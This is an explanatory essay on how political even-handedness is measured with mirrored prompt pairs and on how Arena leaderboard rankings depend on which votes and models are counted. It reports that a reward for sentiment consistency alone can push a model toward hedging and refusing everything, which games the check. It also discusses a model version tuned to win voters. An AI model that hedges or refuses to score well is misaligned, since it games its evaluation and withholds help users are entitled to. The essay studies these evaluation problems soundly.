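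The main finding for pairwise checks is that rewarding only sentiment consistency during training pushes a model towards hedging, refusing and presenting both sides without answering. A model that gives the same cautious overview in response to every political request treats both sides alike, so a judge comparing its answers to two mirrored requests finds nothing wrong.

This resembles a local contraction, which assigns a single score to everyone in one score range. In both cases, removing the differences between results satisfies the pairwise check, even if it makes the results less useful.

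A milder form of uniform caution occurs in practice. Phan and colleagues gave Claude models the system prompt text that Anthropic uses to encourage even-handedness. Sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount, so their average barely changed.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) used Paired Prompts on a small Llama model in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. The original model passed 82% of the pairs, while versions they trained on partisan articles passed between 49% and 65%. But the original also refused most often, at 8.7%, compared with 0.5% for the best retrained version. This is only weak evidence that refusing raises the score, since the partisan articles would have lowered the other versions' scores anyway.

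A model can score well on even-handedness without refusing many requests. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political requests, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5, while its even-handedness improved. Refusals can lower the score if they fall mostly on one political side. In the 2025 test, Llama 4 refused most often and was the least even-handed.

A model that hedged heavily on everything could still do well on all three of Anthropic's measures, as long as it carried out the task. Two equally hedged answers pass the even-handedness measure, and caveats don't count as refusals. On the remaining measure, opposing perspectives, Anthropic treats a higher score as better, even though the top score describes an answer dominated by hedging.

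### How the second measure helps

Helpfulness consistency blocks this shortcut because it grades each answer against what the user asked for, whereas individual fairness sets no minimum standard for answers. If the three grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%, two identical evasive answers score 100% for sentiment and 0% for helpfulness.

Helpfulness consistency by itself has the opposite weakness. A model that eagerly argues whatever position the user requests gets the top score for both answers, even if it attacks one side much more harshly than the other. Developers who rewarded only helpfulness would leave this hidden bias in place.

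Phan and colleagues argue that such a model would score badly on sentiment consistency, because each answer manipulates the reader towards the side the prompt favours. That follows only if the model manipulates more for one side than the other. Two equally misleading essays would be symmetrical, and a judge who strictly compared them would have no reason to mark the pair down.

Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses both measures in a single run. It rewards the model for answers to two sets of about 500 prompts each. For the helpfulness prompts, the reward depends on how directly and thoughtfully the model answers. For the sentiment prompts, it is

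reward = (reward for balance) × (reward for helpfulness).

Multiplying the two parts gives no reward to a perfectly balanced but useless answer and a small reward to a noncommittal one. If each part ran from 0 to 1 and the developers added them instead, the useless answer would still earn half the maximum.

To measure balance during training, Phan and colleagues first had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer for each topic. Gemini then rated each of Qwen's answers from 1, closest to the left-leaning example, to 5, closest to the right-leaning one, and a 3 received the highest reward. The training therefore pulls each answer towards a midpoint set by the examples, without directly comparing two mirrored answers. If Gemini wrote mild left-leaning examples and extreme right-leaning ones, the midpoint would shift to the right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this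 risk and checked the quality of the examples, but they have not tried examples written by people.

The training raised Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 did the final grading, so the gains were not limited to the judge used in training. The effect carried over to Anthropic's pairs, where the score rose from 82% to 98%. But if the grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a sentiment score of 61.5% means the average pair still shows some bias. The model's policy preferences also became more centrist, and Phan and colleagues caution that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus position.

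### Equal treatment on every topic, unequal help for users

A contraction hurts a group whose members are concentrated in the affected range. Similarly, a model that is equally cautious with both political sides can hurt one of them if it is cautious only on some topics. Suppose its answers on climate policy are worth 9 out of 10 to users on both sides, and its hedged answers on immigration are worth 3 to both. Every mirrored pair passes. But if 70% of conservatives' requests are about immigration and 30% about climate, and progressives' requests are the other way round, the average answer is worth 4.8 to conservatives and 7.2 to progressives.

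Helpfulness grades would show that the immigration answers are poor, but not which users are harmed most. To find that out, an auditor would have to weight each topic by how often each side asks about it. Anthropic weighted all pairs equally and suggested that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

The test's tasks also differ from typical use. Many of its prompts request one-sided arguments, while most people who used Claude during the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of U.S. conversations in one week. People were much more likely to want help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still describe a little-known judge unfairly.

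### Shared faults and disputed mirrors

The test measures |h(left) − h(right)|, where h is an answer's quality, so a fault that lowers both values equally doesn't change the result. For example, a model might write equally good essays on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies that use the same wrong figure for the cost of insurance. Both essays might also omit every proposal that neither party supports, which a user who prefers one of those proposals would notice. Checking each answer separately for accuracy and omissions could catch such faults.

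Someone also has to decide which subjects mirror each other, much like choosing the similarity measure in individual fairness. The pairing of Christianity with Islam is disputable. Christians are the majority in the United States and Muslims a small minority, so some people would defend extra caution about attacks on Islam, while others would call it a double standard. Phan and colleagues' test counts this difference in caution as bias. Pairing Islam with Judaism instead might produce a different result for the same model.

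Symmetry can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence. If the evidence for one position is stronger, an accurate model may fail the pair, and could pass by leaving out some of the better evidence. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so whoever chooses the test topics also decides where that consensus ends. Phan and colleagues say their training targets only the contested gap between left- and right-leaning framings and keeps consensus positions, but this depends on choosing subjects that are in fact contested.

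### Swapping countries in the same scenario

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, avoided much of this dispute by keeping the facts identical. They wrote 61 scenarios about violations of international law, such as war crimes or attacks on shipping, in which one country acts against another, and then swapped the two countries' names. Seven open models had to classify the action legally, rate its severity and defend each side.

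A judge model scored from 0 to 15 how differently each chatbot treated the two versions of a request. The main pairs were countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues included control pairs to tell how much of the difference had to do with politics. These were fictional countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, and real ones with no salient recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

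Every model was less consistent on the main pairs than on the controls, by between 0.50 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B). Qwen scored 4.96 on the main pairs, so it must have scored about 2.85 on the controls, where the countries have no quarrel or don't exist. Without the controls, an auditor might have attributed the whole 4.96 to politics. Abboud and colleagues also reworded only the opening sentence and kept the countries the same. This also produced many inconsistencies, but swapping the countries added another 1.24 points.

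An auditor could add a similar control to a left-right test by sending the same request twice and counting how often the grader rates one answer above the other. Swapping names can't replace mirrored requests in such a test, because changing the labels doesn't turn arguments for gun control into arguments for gun rights.

For some models, much of the difference arose because they refused the task or rejected the scenario as false for only one of the two countries. Abboud and colleagues set the scenarios in the future so that they couldn't match real events, but a model that finds an invasion by one country less plausible than the reverse may be drawing on history, and a user could reasonably not consider that bias. The researchers therefore also report results without those pairs.

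### The same topics in 16 languages

Anthropic and Phan et al. focused on American politics. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras et al. (2026) tested 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. For every combination of model, topic and language, they asked for ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral, about 74,000 in total. They converted the passages into numbers that represent their meaning and trained a simple classifier to tell the model's arguments for a position from its arguments against it. The classifier then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two, and the researchers called the average position of those passages the neutral point.

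Each model writes both ends of its own scale, so nobody has to define the political centre. The neutral point can also show a lean that a comparison of two essays would miss, since a model could argue both sides equally well and still favour one when a user asks for a neutral article.

The language of the prompt explained 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, compared with 12% for the choice of model. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language. An auditor who tests only in English would miss the language effect.

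These percentages leave out most of the variation. About 88% of the total was among passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, in response to ten differently worded prompts, so a single answer is a poor guide to a model's position. The language effect may also come partly from the translations, since every model received the same translated phrases. Replacing one word in the prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation could explain the whole language effect only if it mattered much more than a choice between near-synonyms.

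Amayuelas and colleagues also used a version of Anthropic's test on 12,318 pairs of arguments for and against. Their judge rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. More than 82% of pairs passed on most topics, but between 60% and 75% passed on gender, immigration and climate change. When a pair was uneven, the judge favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing one. On those three topics, the supporting side argued for gender policies, migration and environmental policies. The direction was the same for all 11 models, so a customer couldn't avoid the problem by switching between them.

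The models also hedged more when arguing against a position than for one, and refused almost three times as often. This judge passed a pair if the model helped both sides equally or declined both, so a model that refused every request would have got a perfect score.

### How far to trust model graders

All these tests rely on one model to grade another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them. The two models had a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.55. Anthropic calls this moderate.

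The GPT-5 and Claude graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked neutral and helpful but didn't engage with the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex. Claude marked such pairs as uneven, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. A lenient grader can therefore miss one-sided evasion, which mirrored pairs are meant to expose.

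The choice of judge also affects the score. Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges from different developers grade the same pairs, and the share that passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. That 11.3-point difference is larger than the eight points separating the five best models in Anthropic's 2025 test. The judges did agree on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured, so comparisons between topics, or between models under the same judge, are more reliable than any single percentage.

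A grader may also favour answers from its own family of models. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers, although the models' scores were broadly similar when GPT-5 graded a sample. Harris and colleagues used one Claude model to write training articles and another to grade the results, so they treated their findings as directional.

Abboud and colleagues took more precautions. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, came from a developer whose models they weren't testing, and it graded each pair twice with the answers in opposite orders. They compared its grades with those of a second judge model and two people. They also hid the countries' names from both judges in some pairs, which made little difference. Hiding the side is much harder with an essay on abortion, because the argument reveals it.

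## Model leaderboards built from votes on pairs of answers

On model leaderboards, "pairwise" refers to comparing two answers to the same question. People vote for the better answer, and a program turns the votes into a ranking of AI models. Unlike individual fairness, this doesn't involve checking whether a system treats similar cases alike, so there is no similarity measure. Leaderboards are still relevant because someone decides which models to compare, on which questions, and which votes to count, and these decisions are the closest match in AI evaluation to drawing district lines.

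### From votes to scores

The best-known leaderboard started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question, and the platform chooses two unnamed models to answer it. The visitor votes for one answer, or for "tie" or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names.

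Simply counting wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a single score, R. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

A model with a 400-point lead over another has 10 to 1 odds of beating it. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each model. Two models can be ranked even if their answers have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models connect them. If one model usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the formula implies that the first would usually beat the third.

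The scores at the top are now very close. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. By the formula, Carbon would win about 51% of votes against Argon and only about 56% against the model in 29th place, which had 1482 points.

### Three models and no change of mind

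Suppose people ask equal numbers of coding, writing and translation questions, and every voter agrees on how three models rank at each:

- **Coding:** A is best, then B, then C.
- **Writing:** B is best, then C, then A.
- **Translation:** C is best, then A, then B.

A beats B on coding and translation, so it wins two-thirds of the votes between them. In the same way, B wins two-thirds of its votes against C, and C wins two-thirds against A. These results go round in a circle, so no set of scores can match them all. The ranking then depends on which votes the platform collects:

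| Votes counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairings equally, equal mix of questions | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| No votes between A and C | 1120 | 1000 | 880 |
| No votes between A and B | 880 | 1120 | 1000 |
| No votes between B and C | 1000 | 880 | 1120 |
| All pairings equally, half the questions about coding | 1060 | 1000 | 940 |

The ranking can change even when no voter changes their mind. Whoever decides which pairing to leave out can make any of the three models win. If A and C are never compared, the formula predicts from their results against B that A would beat C 80% of the time, although C would actually win two-thirds of the time. Adding coding questions also puts A first.

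The same problem can arise when every pairing occurs but some occur more often. Sargent, Sun and colleagues explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) that if the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fit people's preferences, different ways of choosing pairs can produce different rankings, even with unlimited votes. The usual remedy is to give more weight to votes on rare pairings, so that every pairing counts equally. In the example, this would restore the three-way tie as long as voters sometimes compared A and C.

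Reweighting can't replace votes nobody cast, and it doesn't correct for the mix of questions. The ranking still depends on which models are included. Suppose B's developer adds an identical copy of B, and every pairing counts equally. A now has two opponents it usually beats, while C has two it usually loses to. A moves into first place with 56% of its votes, and C falls to last with 44%.

### How much the mix matters in practice

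The order of models in real votes also depends on who is asking, though the votes don't form such a neat circle. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. When it ranked the models separately for each language family, the overall top five moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Grok-4, one of those five, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some language groups had few votes, so part of this movement is chance, but grouping votes by language spread the scores out much more than grouping them at random.

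The mix of languages has also changed. Russian questions rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). A model that is good at Russian would have gained from this without improving.

Voters' standards changed too, but this affected the ranking much less. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But when voters chose a winner, the stronger model's share of the votes showed no trend in 2024. Comparing two answers therefore seems more reliable over time than judging whether an answer is good enough.

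### Private tests and unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They mainly objected that Arena let developers test unreleased versions under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They identified the developers by prompting the models to name their maker, so some attributions may be wrong.

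Testing many versions of a model raises the best score even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. If 27 identical copies each had a margin of error of ±20 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested two copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models scored between them. In both cases the margins of error overlapped.

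They also found large differences in how often visitors saw each developer's models. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

Training on this data made a small model better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, but not better overall. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

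Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score comes from votes on old questions against old opponents. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the questions shifted from one type to another, and found that retiring one model halfway through produced a different ranking from keeping all four. They did not show how much retirements had changed Arena's real rankings.

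### The platform's reply

Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it, subject to capacity. It said it shows the highest-ranked models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had undercounted open models, which it put at 40.9% of the total. However, their paper lists 29.7% for open-weight models and another 8.9% for fully open-source models, and the sum of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure.

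The larger disagreement was over how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena pointed out that these numbers came from a simulation and depended on how much the simulation assumed the versions varied. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrank to zero as new votes came in.

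Arena's estimate is more convincing for gains that come from luck, since new votes correct those. But scores are so close that even 11 points would have moved the fourth-placed model up to second in the November 2026 ranking.

New votes don't remove the advantage of picking a version that Arena's voters actually prefer. Arena considers this kind of picking a benefit, because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if visitors to Arena want the same things as other users. Meta listed a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters. Arena said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the publicly released version to the leaderboard.

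### The rules in late 2026

Arena has since changed many of its rules. These are some of the most relevant changes in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*:

- **July 2025:** It strengthened its filter for repeats of very common questions, which then excluded about 10% of votes. It also adopted an improved way of giving less weight to common pairings.
- **September 2025:** It began removing votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. It also started marking scores from private tests as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release.
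- **May 2026:** It began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats with a single model. It corrected for two biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same developer as the earlier part of the chat.
- **June 2026:** It launched a separate ranking of AI agents that also uses signs of how well a task went, such as retries and file downloads.

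Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on the number of versions, but Arena adopted neither. It now publishes a list of retired models, and developers who launch a model early on Arena must confirm that they will release the same model to the public.

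Arena also says in the policy that because of reweighting, scores "remain unbiased" however often each model appears. That claim is too strong if it is meant to cover every choice the platform makes. For example, the chats added in May 2026 contain more coding and harder questions than the rest, a shift much like the one in the last row of the three-model table. Arena disclosed this shift but listed no correction for it. Readers can partly avoid the problem by using Arena's separate rankings for coding, expert questions and different occupations.

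### Two votes out of 57,477

Decisions about which votes to exclude can also change the winner. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the ranking. It can miss a smaller set of votes that would change the winner, but the recalculation confirms every change it reports.

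Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. Both votes were surprising losses by the second-ranked model, a version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook the leader, another version of GPT-4.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
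| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| MT-bench (expert judges, 80 set questions) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the winner. It mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. In Pennsylvania, a map's advantage disappeared after small random changes, which suggested that someone had drawn it carefully. The votes removed here were chosen deliberately, not at random, so a fragile lead isn't evidence of manipulation.

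But the result shows how much the platform's filters could affect the ranking. When Arena removes repeated questions, it excludes thousands of times the share of votes that Huang and colleagues needed to exclude to change the winner. Someone who tried several reasonable filters could pick the one that put a favoured model first. Arena applies its filters to all models and publishes the main changes, and none of these studies found that it had chosen a filter for this purpose.

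The simplest protection is to avoid treating a narrow lead as a win. Arena reports margins of error and counts models as tied when the difference between them is too small. These margins can be very wide. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have belonged anywhere from first to 29th. Even so, Huang and colleagues found cases where a model was the only leader after allowing for these margins, but lost that position when a few votes were removed.

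### How far this resembles gerrymandering

Even when every pairing has equal weight, different sets of models and questions can produce different winners. Adding a copy of B put A first, though every pairing still had equal weight. This is a little like a mapmaker changing who wins an election by redrawing districts while keeping their populations equal.

Räz described a different kind of gerrymandering. His changes to job applicants' scores satisfy individual fairness for every pair of people. Leaderboards have no such condition to satisfy, because nobody has defined how similar two models are or required similar models to get similar scores. The closest thing to a pairwise check was Singh and colleagues' test with identical copies. The copies scored 17 points apart despite being at distance zero, which would fail a strict check, although the difference could easily be chance.

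Leaderboards have no clear counterpart to packing and cracking either, because they don't divide voters into districts where surplus votes are wasted. Publishing only the best of many private scores is more like the way New York employers seem to have posted favourable bias audits and withheld bad ones.
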